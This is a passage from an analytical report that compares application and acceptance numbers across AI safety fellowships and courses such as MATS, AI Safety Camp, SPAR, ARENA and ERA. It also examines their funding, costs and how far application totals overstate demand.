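| Accepted an offer | 108 | 4.9% |

The first screen removed 212 people, and the scoring that followed removed 1,187, more than half of all applicants. MATS used the scores to cut the pool to a size that the streams could review, so the cutoff depended partly on how many applications mentors could read. A rejection at this stage therefore doesn't prove that someone was unqualified. But according to MATS, the streams ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of those who advanced, so applicants just below the cutoff probably had little chance.

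The streams then had 804 people to consider. They took no further step with 285, and another 330 advanced but no stream ranked them. The remaining 189 met the mentors' standard.

MATS gives different numbers for Stage 3: about 600 applicants who advanced on their scores in its description of the process, 804 in its funnel, and 1,059 in its matching analysis. The 600 probably covers only the empirical track (experimental research on AI models), which has 638 people at Stage 3 in the funnel. The gap between 804 and 1,059 seems to come from a difference in definition. In its analysis of returning applicants, MATS counts 791 empirical applicants at Stage 3 instead of 638, but both that analysis and the funnel have 147 whom a stream ranked, so the difference seems to affect the middle of the funnel but not the end. Someone who reached Stage 3 had a 16% chance of an offer if 804 people got that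 far, and a 12% chance if 1,059 did.

The empirical track had by far the most applicants, with 1,683. Theory had 687, policy and strategy 445, technical governance 373, and compute infrastructure 277. These add up to 3,465, which overstates the number of applicants by 57% because people could choose several tracks. About 6.4% of the people who chose the empirical track received an offer, compared with 5.2% for theory and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. The commentary is unreliable here too, because MATS describes theory and compute infrastructure as having higher pass rates at most stages. The track figures also don't measure how hard each track was to enter, because someone who chose both theory and empirical work and got an offer from an empirical stream counts as a success in both.

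Of the 126 people with offers, 108 (86%) accepted. Of those, 40 joined the stream they had ranked first and 26 joined their second or third choice. The intake was 12 short of the planned 120, even though 63 people were on the waiting list. But the analysis dates from May 10, about three weeks before the program began, and MATS may have made more offers after that. If it did reach 120, the acceptance rate by intake was 5.4%.

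## What do AI Safety Camp, SERI and university groups show?

MATS's regular application counts begin in summer 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so they show little about how many people wanted to do this work before then. AI Safety Camp's counts go back to 2018. The camp can also add places more easily than MATS because it costs far less and, since 2023, has found project leaders through an open application instead of relying on a small circle of senior researchers. Reading groups and introductory courses can expand even faster, but their records are less complete.

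### AI Safety Camp from 2018 to 2026

AI Safety Camp calls its cohorts editions and keeps a running document of statistics on them. The document covers the first ten editions, and the table's rows for those editions come from it.

| Edition and start | Format | Applicants | Accepted | Joined | Teams | Acceptance rate (by intake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2018 | In person | 31 | 27 | 20 | 5 | 65% |
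| 2, October 2018 | In person | 57 | 37 | 27 | 10 | 47% |
| 3, April 2019 | In person | 69 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 41% |
| 4, May 2020 | Online | 36 | 32 | 24 | 6 | 67% |
| 5, January 2021 | Online | 39 | 23 | 22 | 12 | 56% |
| 6, January 2022 | Online | 229 | 49 | 45 | 13 | 20% |
| 7, October 2022 | In person | Invitation only | 12 | 11 | 3 | – |
| 8, January 2023 | Online | 219 | 81 | 65 | 16 | 30% |
| 9, January 2024 | Online | 240 | 156 | 122 | 29 | 51% |
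| 10, January 2025 | Online | 418 | 173 | 156 | 31 | 37% |
| 11, January 2026 | Online | – | – | – | 27 (advertised) | – |

From the eighth edition on, the table includes only team members. Research leads, who propose and run the projects, apply separately. The camp admitted 14 of 22 research lead applicants in the eighth edition, 24 of 40 in the ninth and 31 of 51 in the tenth.

AI Safety Camp's published totals don't always agree. Its funding appeal for the tenth edition reported 251 participants and 74 teams over the first eight editions. The teams in the table add up to 74, but the participants add up to 242, or 256 with the eighth edition's research leads. The appeal also lists 27 people accepted and 20 attending in 2018, while the organizers' account of the first camp lists 25 accepted and 21 attending.

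The figures for the ninth edition are the most confusing. AI Safety Camp reported 130 participants in 26 projects in January 2024, and AI Safety Camp (2024) reported 159 when the edition ended. But according to the statistics document, the number of team members fell from 122 at the start to 108 at the end. The 159 probably includes research leads and people who dropped out, although 122 team members and 24 leads add up to only 146.

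### A jump before ChatGPT and another in 2024

Applications stayed below 70 for the first five editions, then rose from 39 to 229 in one year. This jump, the largest in the series, came about a year before ChatGPT was released.

The sixth edition of AI Safety Camp was the first in which people applied to work on a problem that a mentor had picked, according to a comment by the camp's program coordinator under *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an essay based on interviews with participants and mentors. Teams in the early editions had chosen their own topics, but now a newcomer could apply to a specific project without having a research idea. The camp also had much more money than before, with $85,000 to cover that edition and the retreat that followed. That summer, 168 people had taken an online introductory course on AI safety, and some of them were presumably looking for a next step.

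The essay used the camp's 229 applicants to estimate how many people wanted to try alignment research in 2022. It guessed that only 10 to 20% of those people had the time and motivation to apply, and arrived at a total of more than 2,000. A total that high requires a share near 10%. At 20%, it would be about 1,150, which is still many times the number of places that existed.

ChatGPT had surprisingly little effect on the number of applicants to the camp. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, five weeks before the eighth edition began, so most of that edition's 219 applicants had probably applied already. Only 240 people applied to the ninth edition, around November 2023, after a year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been in the news constantly. (The fundraising appeal gives 222, which may be an earlier count.) Competition could have hidden some growth in interest, since the organizers worried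 at the time about losing applicants to newer programs.

The next year, 418 people applied, an increase of 74%. *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, by Remmelt Ellen, gives 405 applications and growth of 65%. This increase is one of the better measures of rising interest at any program, because so little else changed. The camp planned to keep the same format and calendar, and the number of teams only rose from 29 to 31, so extra places can't explain many of the extra applicants. However, the camp's public appeals for money may have made it better known, and a different set of projects may have attracted different people. MATS's winter applications roughly doubled over about the same period.

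### Why the camp could take more people

Between the eighth and tenth editions of AI Safety Camp, applications grew by a factor of 1.9 and intake by a factor of 2.4. So getting into the camp became easier, on average, while getting into MATS became harder.

Most of AI Safety Camp's expansion came in the ninth edition. The number of teams rose from 16 to 29 and the number of people accepted from 81 to 156, while the number of applicants barely grew. This suggests that a shortage of teams had kept out some of the 138 people the camp rejected the year before. But the research leads may have been less strict in the ninth edition, and the camp doesn't publish scores that could rule this out.

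Two changes made the expansion possible. First, the camp opened applications for research leads, who plan a project and work on it with a team. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, considers this much easier than giving general mentorship. She has said that projects only had to meet a minimum standard and didn't compete with one another for places. Second, the camp let leads choose their own teams. Reviewing team applications had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp, and reviewers often couldn't tell whether someone suited a project that needed particular skills. Leads now write their own questions and hold the interviews. In the tenth edition they interviewed 258 of the 418 applicants (about 62%), which two or three organizers could hardly have done alone.

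The organizers still limit the number of projects, because they give individual feedback on every proposal. In 2024 they called this the biggest bottleneck in the program. The extra applicants to the tenth edition therefore mostly went into larger teams, of about five members instead of four.

### How the camp nearly closed in 2024

The camp almost ran out of money while its intake was growing fastest. Some of its earlier grants had come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and the camp set aside $255,000 in case it had to return the money to FTX's creditors. In June 2023 it froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth edition as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, but it was earmarked for participants' stipends.

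In January 2024 the two organizers announced that they had no savings left to do this again and would not run a tenth edition without funding. One former participant had given €5,000. Five others had offered a total of $7,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, refundable unless the camp reached $28,000. By the end of the ninth edition, the appeal had raised just enough to pay both organizers for one more year. Manifund donors eventually gave $65,500 for the tenth edition.

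The large funders had stayed away partly because they doubted the projects. Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, was not excited by nearly all the research directions and thought the research leads were much worse than in earlier years. Another critic argued that MATS was now more prestigious, so the camp should not expect to attract the best people. The donor of the €5,000 disagreed and thought MATS and similar programs were far too small to replace the camp. Four of the six people on the donor's team at Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, had attended it.

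Linsefors's reply is the most relevant to unmet demand. Linsefors argued that anyone who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running must believe that only the top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. The second belief is very hard to defend, and some of the camp's participants have gone on to MATS. This shows that selective programs miss some good people, but not how many, or whether a team led by a relative beginner is the best place for them. Application counts can't settle the argument with Habryka, because 240 people may want to join projects that an expert thinks are weak.

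### What an extra project cost

For the eleventh edition, Ellen told donors what the camp would do at four levels of funding.

| Amount raised | Projects | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | Informal support, with no full edition |
| $40,000 | 25 | Two organizers |
| $70,000 | 35 | A third organizer |
| $300,000 | 40 | Stipends for participants |

Raising funding from $40,000 to $70,000 would have added ten projects, at $3,000 each. Projects in the tenth edition averaged five team members and one research lead, so the added cost would have been $500 per person. Kidd's figure for an additional MATS fellow is $40,800, about 80 times as much.

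The comparison overstates the camp's cost advantage, because its participants work part-time and the $500 includes no stipend. Ten hours a week for three months is about 130 hours, while a MATS fellow working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks does 480. Per hour of research, an extra MATS place costs roughly 22 times as much. The camp's stipends are $1,500 for a research lead and $1,000 for a team member, plus 9% in fees. If everyone on a team of six took a stipend, an extra project would cost about $10,000, or $1,700 per person.

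The $3,000 is also an average over ten projects. Nearly all of the money would have gone to the third organizer, so the 26th project would have required a new salary and the next nine would have added very little cost. The first 25 projects come to about $2,400 each, including at least $21,000 that the camp planned to add from earlier editions. Without that money, the figure is $1,600.

Ellen's appeal raised $45,115, slightly more than needed for 25 projects. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists 27 public projects, down from 32 a year earlier. Ellen had thought there was enough demand for 40 projects. If that was right, the eleventh edition shrank for lack of money while interest was rising. An application count would help to test this, but the camp's statistics stop at the tenth edition.

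In January 2026, the fundraiser for the twelfth edition had raised nothing on Manifund with 41 days to go, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen put basic operating costs at up to $126,000 and told donors that more and more early-career professionals wanted to try AI safety work. Fundraisers have an incentive to say this, but the jump in applications to the tenth edition supports it.

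### Summer fellowships before ChatGPT

The summer research fellowships at Stanford and Cambridge were closer to MATS, offering several weeks of paid research under a mentor. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) limited its fellowship to Stanford students in 2020. In 2021 it opened the fellowship to applicants worldwide as a ten-week online program, partly because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was not running a summer fellowship that year (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, 2021). The sister programs in Cambridge and Switzerland were called CERI and CHERI.

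The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) reportedly received 650 applications for 24 fellowship places. This figure is second-hand. A commenter named Rina took it from a survey of the three summer programs and posted it in December 2022 under Nandini Shiralkar's *Announcing ERA* (2022), a post about the fellowship's move to a new organization. Shiralkar replied to Rina about the application form and didn't dispute the number. It appears to refer to the 2022 fellowship, which had an application deadline of April 3, 2022, almost eight months before ChatGPT came out.

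If the number is right, CERI accepted 3.7% of applicants, a lower rate than MATS had in summer 2026. CERI's 650 applications were about seven times the number MATS probably received for its summer 2022 cohort and nearly three times the number AI Safety Camp had received a few months earlier. Competition for some places in this field was therefore already intense before ChatGPT was released.

Rina knew people who had spent more than five hours on an application to one of these fellowships and were frustrated to get no feedback. Shiralkar answered that CERI had made its form long on purpose, so that people would explore the field and organize their thoughts while filling it in. The length probably reduced the number of applications.

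But CERI's applicants were a different group from those who apply to MATS. More than 60% of its 2022 fellows were undergraduates, and a paid summer in Cambridge with free accommodation would have appealed to many students who had no firm plan to work on AI. Like SERI's, the fellowship covered every kind of existential risk, so an unknown share of the 650 applicants had no interest in AI safety. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* features projects including a model of a bird flu outbreak and a study of what people could eat if sunlight were sharply reduced, alongside work on China's AI policy.

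Public application counts for SERI's first three summers and for the Swiss program are hard to find, but grants roughly indicate how many people SERI could take. Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for stipends in 2021, which would have paid for 28 people at the previous summer's rate of $7,500. It later recommended another $400,000 for the summer fellowship. Cambridge's program received $509,543, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*. If all of it paid for the 24 places in 2022, each place cost about $21,000, half the current cost of an extra MATS fellow.

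The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) still runs its fellowship, and its summer 2026 listing had 164 active applications after applications closed, according to a notice to administrators on Stanford's application system. The fellowship was again open only to Stanford students and offered a stipend of $8,000. The listing doesn't give the number of places. A total of 164 is substantial for one university, especially since the program requires full-time work on campus all summer. It can't be compared with the 650 at Cambridge, where applicants came from many countries, and without an earlier Stanford count it can't show a trend.

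### The course that expected 50 applicants

BlueDot's introductory courses grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, which in 2020 was the one local discussion group for people curious about AI safety. It had no set curriculum, and keen newcomers tended to leave because they lacked the background to follow the conversation. Attendance would therefore have been a very poor measure of interest in the subject.

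Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to write a curriculum. EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, tested it from January to March 2021 on ten people who led AI safety groups elsewhere, so that they could teach later rounds. It opened the second round to everyone in late May. The organizer expected about 50 applications and received 268, though the write-up of the course also gives the number as 258. The course accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators to lead their weekly discussions.

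Some of the unexpected demand had little to do with AI. The organizer pointed out that many people were living under lockdowns and looking for things to do online. EA Cambridge also had funding to send every applicant a free book about AI safety, which gave people another reason to apply. But around 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three quarters of the discussions, which required two hours of reading a week, so most participants clearly wanted more than the book.

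EA Cambridge admitted only applicants who fitted the course's target audience, and only as many as it had facilitators for. It thought it had probably rejected many good applicants. For the next round, in early 2022, it offered facilitators £800 each and still expected to have too few. With six participants per facilitator, that is about £133 per place.

The courses have grown since then, and BlueDot Impact has now trained more than 10,000 people in total. If that total covers the roughly five years since the first rounds, the average is about 2,000 people a year, compared with 168 in summer 2021. The average doesn't show how much of the growth came after ChatGPT's release.

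### Why reading groups can grow quickly

A reading group leader has to know the material and be able to run a discussion, but doesn't have to be an established researcher. Someone who finishes the course in one term can often lead a group in the next, so students can supply the teachers for a larger number of students. If the previous facilitators all stop, the size of the next term is

next term's places = this term's participants × share who return as facilitators × participants per facilitator

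MIT's student group runs reading groups of about ten participants and two facilitators, so the program stays the same size if 20% of participants come back to facilitate and doubles every term if 40% do. The early Cambridge course grew faster, from ten participants to 168 in about half a year, because it could also recruit facilitators who had learned about AI safety elsewhere.

When more people sign up for a reading group, volunteers can start another one using a public curriculum and a free room. A fellowship can't grow this way because it needs experienced mentors and far more money for each place. Enrolment in reading groups is therefore capped less often and may follow interest more closely than fellowship intake does. It measures a weaker kind of interest, though, because reading for two hours a week is a much smaller commitment than moving to Berkeley for three months.

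A university group depends on an organizer to book the room, advertise and find facilitators, and many campuses don't have one. A university with 50 interested students but no organizer enrols none of them. A group can also disappear when its founder graduates, even if the remaining students are just as interested as before.

Kairos tries to solve this problem through Pathfinder, a program that gives university group organizers funding and mentorship from more experienced organizers. Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder grew from 15 organizers per semester to over 100. Kairos was founded in mid-2024, so this nearly sevenfold growth took about two years at most, which is faster than MATS or AI Safety Camp grew over any similar period since 2022. Kairos still had only three staff in January 2026, which shows that this kind of program needs few central staff.

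The sevenfold increase counts only the organizers whom Kairos supports, so it doesn't show that student interest grew sevenfold. Some of them may have been running groups before Pathfinder existed, and several may work on the same campus. Kairos doesn't say how many groups they run or how many students take part. More students wanting to organize a group is still a fairly strong sign of interest, given the work involved, but Kairos also had more money to offer them.

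Support for organizers will make total enrolment harder to interpret. Kairos plans to start groups at more top universities, hire regional organizers who each look after several groups, and set up residencies where organizers can learn from one another. If ten campuses have groups of 20 students each and Kairos helps start groups of the same size on 20 more, enrolment would triple from 200 to 600, even if interest on the original ten hadn't changed and students on the new campuses had been interested all along.

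Comparing the same campuses over time would avoid this problem. If groups at Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford each counted the students who attended most of their sessions every term, starting before November 2022, a rise at all five would be hard to attribute to new organizers. The groups would also need to record how many students they turned away, because a popular group can run out of facilitators, as the Cambridge course did in 2021.

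## Have SPAR and the newer fellowships kept pace with applications?

SPAR roughly kept pace with applications until early 2026 and then fell behind. Like AI Safety Camp, it is part-time and remote, so it can add places cheaply. It grew from 46 projects in early 2025 to more than 130 a year later. But applications then rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in about six months, and places almost certainly grew much more slowly. Among the newer fellowships, ARENA, a training program in London, had twice as many applicants in 2026 as in late 2025 but no more places. Pivotal, a research fellowship in the same city, still reports an acceptance rate close to its earlier one.

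### SPAR round by round

| Round | Applications closed | Projects | Applicants | Mentees | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | January 8, 2025 | 46 | – | – | – |
| Fall 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 80 | About 1,700 (inferred) | 309 | About 18% |
| Spring 2026 | January 14, 2026 | Over 130 | 2,400 | – | 13–21% (inferred) |
| Fall 2026 | – | – | 6,000 | Well over 500 (expected) | Around 10% (estimated) |

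SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025. For the fall, SPAR (2025) listed more than 80 and expected to take over 200 mentees (participants). According to Kairos, it ended up with 309 in 55 countries, or just under four per project. SPAR then listed over 130 projects for spring 2026, which it described as an increase of about 50%, and said it had not changed its standard for mentors. Eleven of those projects were in biosecurity, a new subject for the program, so some of that round's applicants may not have been interested in AI safety.

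When Kairos announced a $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving in the second half of 2026, it reported 6,000 applications for the current round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. The announcement doesn't name the rounds, but Kairos had told applicants in January that spring would probably be the only round until fall (Kairos, 2026, *Kairos's Quick takes*). The 2,400 applications were therefore almost certainly for spring 2026 and the 6,000 for fall 2026.

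The number of mentees SPAR took in spring 2026 is missing. If it took the same number as in fall 2025, it accepted 13% of applicants. If it kept the same number of mentees per project, it accepted about 500, or 21%. The fall 2025 rate was between these rates, so there is no sign that SPAR had become harder to get into by early 2026.

In fall 2026, however, SPAR's acceptance rate fell, even though the program had already quintupled in size since Kairos took it over. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people, and 600 would be 10% of applicants. Matching the 18% rate of a year earlier would have taken 1,080 places.

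Kairos also says that a larger share of applications are now weak. The number of strong ones has risen too, but more slowly, so a strong applicant's chances have probably fallen by less than the overall acceptance rate.

### Do the 6,000 applications come from 6,000 people?

Kairos doesn't say whether its totals count people or applications to individual projects. The difference could be large, because people can apply to several SPAR projects at once. But the fall 2025 figures indicate which is more likely.

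SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives the share of applicants who got a place on at least one project that fall:

| Projects applied to | Share who got a place |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), a blog post by someone who got in, reports an overall acceptance rate of around 18%. If 309 mentees were 18% of applicants, about 1,700 people applied.

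An overall rate of 18% also implies that the average person applied to between 2.25 and about 4.1 projects. The average would be 2.25 if three quarters of the applicants chose one project and the rest chose six (0.75 × 13% + 0.25 × 33% = 18%). The 1,700 people therefore sent between 3,900 and 7,100 project applications.

The 2,400 figure for spring 2026 probably counts people, or general application forms, which each person fills out once. If it counted project applications, the total would have fallen by at least 38% in a round with about 50% more projects, which is hard to believe. The 6,000 figure presumably uses the same definition, since Kairos compares the two directly.

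The weak point in this argument is the 18% rate, which yeedrag gives without a source. If the true rate was close to 13%, the lowest that SPAR's figures allow, 2,400 project applications would be possible. But then almost nobody could have applied to more than two projects, and SPAR probably wouldn't have published separate rates for people who did.

The same round therefore had an acceptance rate of about 18% per person and 4 to 8% per project application. The odds varied widely between projects, with 249 applications for the most popular and five for the least popular. If each took the average of about four mentees, the first accepted fewer than 2% of its applicants and the second accepted most of its five.

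SPAR recommends applying to many projects, and this does seem to help, but less than the number of extra applications would suggest. If each application independently had the same chance of success as one from someone who applied to only one or two projects, a person who applied to eight would get a place about half the time. In fact, 33% of people who sent 6 to 10 applications got one. Some people are probably rejected by several mentors for the same reason, and someone who writes eight applications has less time for each.

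### The correction to 1,500

Kairos, SPAR's parent organization, has also corrected a rumor about application numbers for another program, the Generator Residency. Kairos announced the three-month program in April 2026 with Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for AI safety in Berkeley. The residency is for people who want to run projects and organizations instead of doing research. A commenter, Ochotnicka, had heard that 6,000 people applied, but said there was no proof. Kairos replied that there had been 1,500 applications.

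The residency planned to take 15 to 30 people and took 27, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Its acceptance rate by intake was therefore 1.8%. The rumored 6,000 matches SPAR's total for fall 2026, so readers could easily apply the correction to SPAR by mistake.

### The latest numbers from other programs

ARENA teaches the machine learning skills that AI safety research requires, in person over about five weeks. It reports about 280 applications for its sixth round, in September 2025, which had 27 participants. The seventh round had about 370 applications for 30 places. ARENA received 571 applications for the eighth round, made 30 offers and started with 27 people.

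Applications doubled between the sixth and eighth rounds while the number of places hardly changed, which is fairly good evidence of growing interest. But the sixth round had unusually few applications. The increase from the fifth round, which had about 330 applications, to the eighth was 73%.

ERA, the successor to the Cambridge summer fellowship described earlier, may be the most selective program of all. According to yeedrag, who received an offer, about 20% of applicants reached the first interview, 3% reached the final one, and 1% got an offer. ERA's *About the Fellowship* also says that the top 20% or so get a first interview. The 1% is more doubtful because yeedrag gives these rates from memory.

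A small error in the acceptance rate ERA gave would greatly change the implied number of applicants. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a planned intake of 30 to 35 for winter 2027. If the cohort that yeedrag applied to was the same size, a 1% rate implies 3,000 to 3,500 applicants, well above the roughly 2,200 who applied to MATS for summer 2026. A 1.5% rate implies 2,000 to 2,300 applicants.

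The Cooperative AI Foundation funds PhD students who study how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places in 2026, 35% more than for the first cohort in 2025, which implies about 180 that year. Only people doing or starting a doctorate can use this funding, so its applicants come from a much smaller group than SPAR's.

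Short programs can attract many applicants too. Two of the Generator residents organized Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in September 2026 for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. It received over 700 applications. Jacob Brinton writes in *Lateral Workshop applications* that the organizers added places but still had to turn away some of the best candidates. Many more people can take a long weekend off for a workshop than can leave a job for a three-month fellowship.

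Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and its placements now last four months, down from six in the pilot. LASR Labs runs a 13-week program in London, where participants work in teams of three or four to write a research paper and are each paid £15,000. Anthropic's latest call for applicants doesn't include the number of people who apply, and neither does the LASR Labs call.

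| Program | Round | Applications | Places | Acceptance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Fall 2026 | 6,000 | Well over 500 (expected) | Around 10% (estimated) | Kairos |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | 2026 | 240 | 14 | 5.8% by intake | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| ARENA 8.0 | 2026 | 571 | 30 offers, 27 started | 5.3% by offers, 4.7% by intake | ARENA |
| Pivotal | June–August 2026 | About 800 (inferred) | About 25 | About 3% (its typical rate) | Pivotal |
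| Generator Residency | June–August 2026 | 1,500 | 27 | 1.8% by intake | Kairos |
| ERA | Winter 2026 | – | – | About 1% by offers (from memory) | yeedrag |
| ERA | January–March 2027 | – | 30–35 (planned) | – | ERA |
| Lateral Workshop | September 2026 | Over 700 | – | – | Jacob |
| Anthropic Fellows | Early 2025 to late 2026 | – | Over 200 in total | – | Anthropic |

The table leaves out several well-known fellowships, including Astra, PIBBSS, OpenAI's program, and the policy fellowships at GovAI and IAPS. The programs it includes may not be typical of the rest.

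The rates aren't directly comparable either. ERA's form takes about two hours and Pivotal's main form takes less than one, while the PhD fellowship asks for a research proposal. Pivotal, like MATS, shortened its form for 2026. It also pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it accepts.

### Did capacity grow as fast as interest?

Replying to someone who had the impression that fellowships were getting more competitive every year, Pivotal's staff guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed largely constant for about two years, because capacity had grown along with interest. Pivotal itself went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

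Pivotal's own acceptance rate looks stable. Its staff once estimated it at about 3.5%, and Pivotal (2026) describes about 3% as typical. Both figures are rounded, so the difference between them means very little. But if the rate was 3.5% in both 2024 and 2025, applications must have risen from about 430 to about 1,090, and the example can't confirm that rise because it gives only the number of places. The 38 places may also cover more than one cohort, since the mid-2026 cohort had only about 25. In that case, Pivotal grew partly by running its program more often.

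Other programs give a mixed picture.

| Program | Earlier acceptance rate | Later acceptance rate | Intake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 15% (winter 2023–24) | 6.7% (summer 2025) | 63 to 98 |
| AI Safety Camp | 51% (January 2024) | 37% (January 2025) | 122 to 156 |
| ARENA | 9.6% (September 2025) | 4.7% (2026) | 27 to 27 |
| SPAR | About 18% (fall 2025) | Around 10% (fall 2026) | 309 to well over 500 |

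MATS and AI Safety Camp both expanded during the years Pivotal was describing but still became harder to get into, contrary to Pivotal's account. SPAR fits that account better, at least at first. Between fall 2025 and spring 2026, its applicants increased by about 40% and its projects by about 50%.

ARENA's acceptance rate probably didn't change much in 2025 either, but its capacity didn't have to grow much to keep the rate steady. Applications went from about 330 to 280 and then to 370, for around 30 places.

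Pivotal's explanation was a guess made before the mid-2026 round, and newer figures contradict it. SPAR's applications grew 2.5 times in a single round, and ARENA's grew by 54% between its seventh and eighth rounds with no extra places. The explanation was reasonable for some programs up to early 2026, but it was never true of the whole field.

Pivotal's staff also thought the best fellows had become more exceptional while the weakest person admitted was about as good as before. That would follow if the acceptance rate and the mix of applicants both stayed the same. If the mix gets weaker, as Kairos says it has at SPAR, a program that keeps accepting 3% has to lower its standard. Pivotal could check this by comparing how its mentors rated the last few people admitted in each cohort.

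Capacity can also grow through new programs. Kairos and Constellation counted more than 20 research fellowships launched over the past few years. Each one adds places without changing the intake of existing programs. So if people respond by applying to more programs, every program's acceptance rate could fall while a good applicant's chance of getting in somewhere stays the same.

### How many fellows there are in total

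In spring 2026, Weronika Żurek, who took part in the Astra fellowship's field-building track, reviewed the available evidence on hiring and training. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research fellowships that year and found that many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Żurek probably took the total from SPAR's parent organization, Kairos, and Constellation, which published the same range in April 2026, shortly before Żurek collected material for the review. The two publications therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Kairos and Constellation listed 20 programs and based their estimate on public and private information, partly extrapolating from actual numbers that ended in late 2024. After two years of fast and uneven growth, such a projection could easily be off by several hundred people.

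Part-time programs make up a large share of the list's total. If SPAR took at least as many people in spring 2026 as in the previous fall, its two rounds that year took more than 800 in total. AI Safety Camp's 27 projects would add about 135 at the usual five team members each. Together, these two remote programs would account for around 40% of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows. Some of the other 18 programs also require less commitment than a full-time fellowship. MARS, for example, is unpaid and almost entirely online, with two weeks in Cambridge, according to yeedrag.

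The number of people in full-time, paid placements like MATS is much smaller than the total of 2,000 researchers the field trains each year. That total may count some people twice, since someone can take part in SPAR in the spring and a full-time fellowship in the summer.

The large part-time programs also explain how the field can have so many fellows when so many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Żurek counts a fellowship with 25 places the same as SPAR with 500, so the programs with the lowest rates don't necessarily have most of the places. SPAR accepts around 10% even after its surge, and AI Safety Camp accepted 37% in its tenth edition. A beginner who looked only at the most selective fellowships would underestimate the chances of doing a research project somewhere.

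Żurek described the data on acceptance rates as "not-yet-published" and coming soon. No fuller version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so it's unclear which programs were below 3%, or whether the rates are based on offers or intake. Of the programs discussed here, only the Generator Residency is clearly below 3%, and it isn't a research fellowship. ERA is probably below 3% too, and Pivotal is close. The finding is plausible for small, paid, full-time programs, but readers can't yet check it. Żurek also reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. If so, some of these low rates aren't caused by a shortage of places.

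Policy and governance fellowships are even harder to count. Żurek identified 15 to 20 and guessed that together they produce several hundred fellows a year. Some of these fellows are already in the total of 2,000 to 2,500, because the list of 20 research programs includes GovAI and IAPS.

Programs for people who don't want to do research are much smaller. Kairos and Constellation counted about seven, in areas from journalism to starting companies, with roughly 300 fellows expected in total in 2026. They published that count to argue for more such programs while launching their own, the Generator Residency. It then received 1,500 applications, about five times the number of places in all seven.

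## How many distinct, qualified people stand behind the applications?

The latest rounds of SPAR, MATS, Pivotal, ARENA and the Cooperative AI fellowship drew about 9,800 applications in total. Fewer than 9,800 people sent them, because someone who applied to three of the programs is counted three times. Only some of those people would have met the programs' standards.

### Why totals overstate interest

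The number of applications equals the number of people multiplied by the average number of applications each person sends. Suppose ten programs have 500 places between them and receive 10,000 applications, and nobody takes two places. The applications could come from 10,000, 4,000 or 2,500 people:

| People | Applications per person | Places as a share of applications | Share of people who get a place |
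|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4,000 | 2.5 | 5% | 12.5% |
| 2,500 | 4 | 5% | 20% |

The programs would publish the same numbers in all three cases.

Suppose the same 4,000 people compete for 500 places two years in a row, sending an average of 2.5 applications each in the first year and 4 in the second. The total rises from 10,000 to 16,000. If the extra applications are spread evenly, every program gets 60% more applicants, and its acceptance rate falls from 5% to 3.1%. But 12.5% of the people still get a place. If each person had kept sending 2.5 applications, the same rise would have required 2,400 more people.

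Adding up one program's cohorts counts some people more than once, since about a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied there before. Adding up several programs' waiting lists overstates unmet demand because the same person can be on more than one list.

SPAR, the largest program, received 6,000 applications for fall 2026, probably from 6,000 different people. If so, the 9,800 applications came from between 6,000 and 9,800 people, who submitted at most 1.6 applications each on average. The average across the field is probably higher, because this total leaves out Astra, ERA, Anthropic's fellowship and many others, and some of their applicants must also have applied to SPAR or MATS.

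### Overlap among alumni and among applicants

The best-known data on overlap between programs cover people who were admitted. Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both. ERA fellows were the most likely to go on to another program (20%, compared with 7% at MATS). Clay's counts for the nine fellowships add up to 665 rather than 647, probably because 18 people appear under two of them.

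Overlap among alumni is a poor guide to overlap among applicants. If 2,000 people all apply to the same two fellowships and each fellowship picks 5% of them at random, each will have 100 alumni, and on average five people will get into both. Those five are less than 3% of the 195 distinct alumni, even though every applicant applied to both fellowships.

Programs don't select at random, and someone who impresses one program will often impress another, which raises the overlap among alumni. A first fellowship may also help people get a second. But many people stop applying once they have an offer, and Clay's data include people still in their first fellowship, both of which lower the overlap. The 21.5% is therefore compatible with a very wide range of overlap among applicants.

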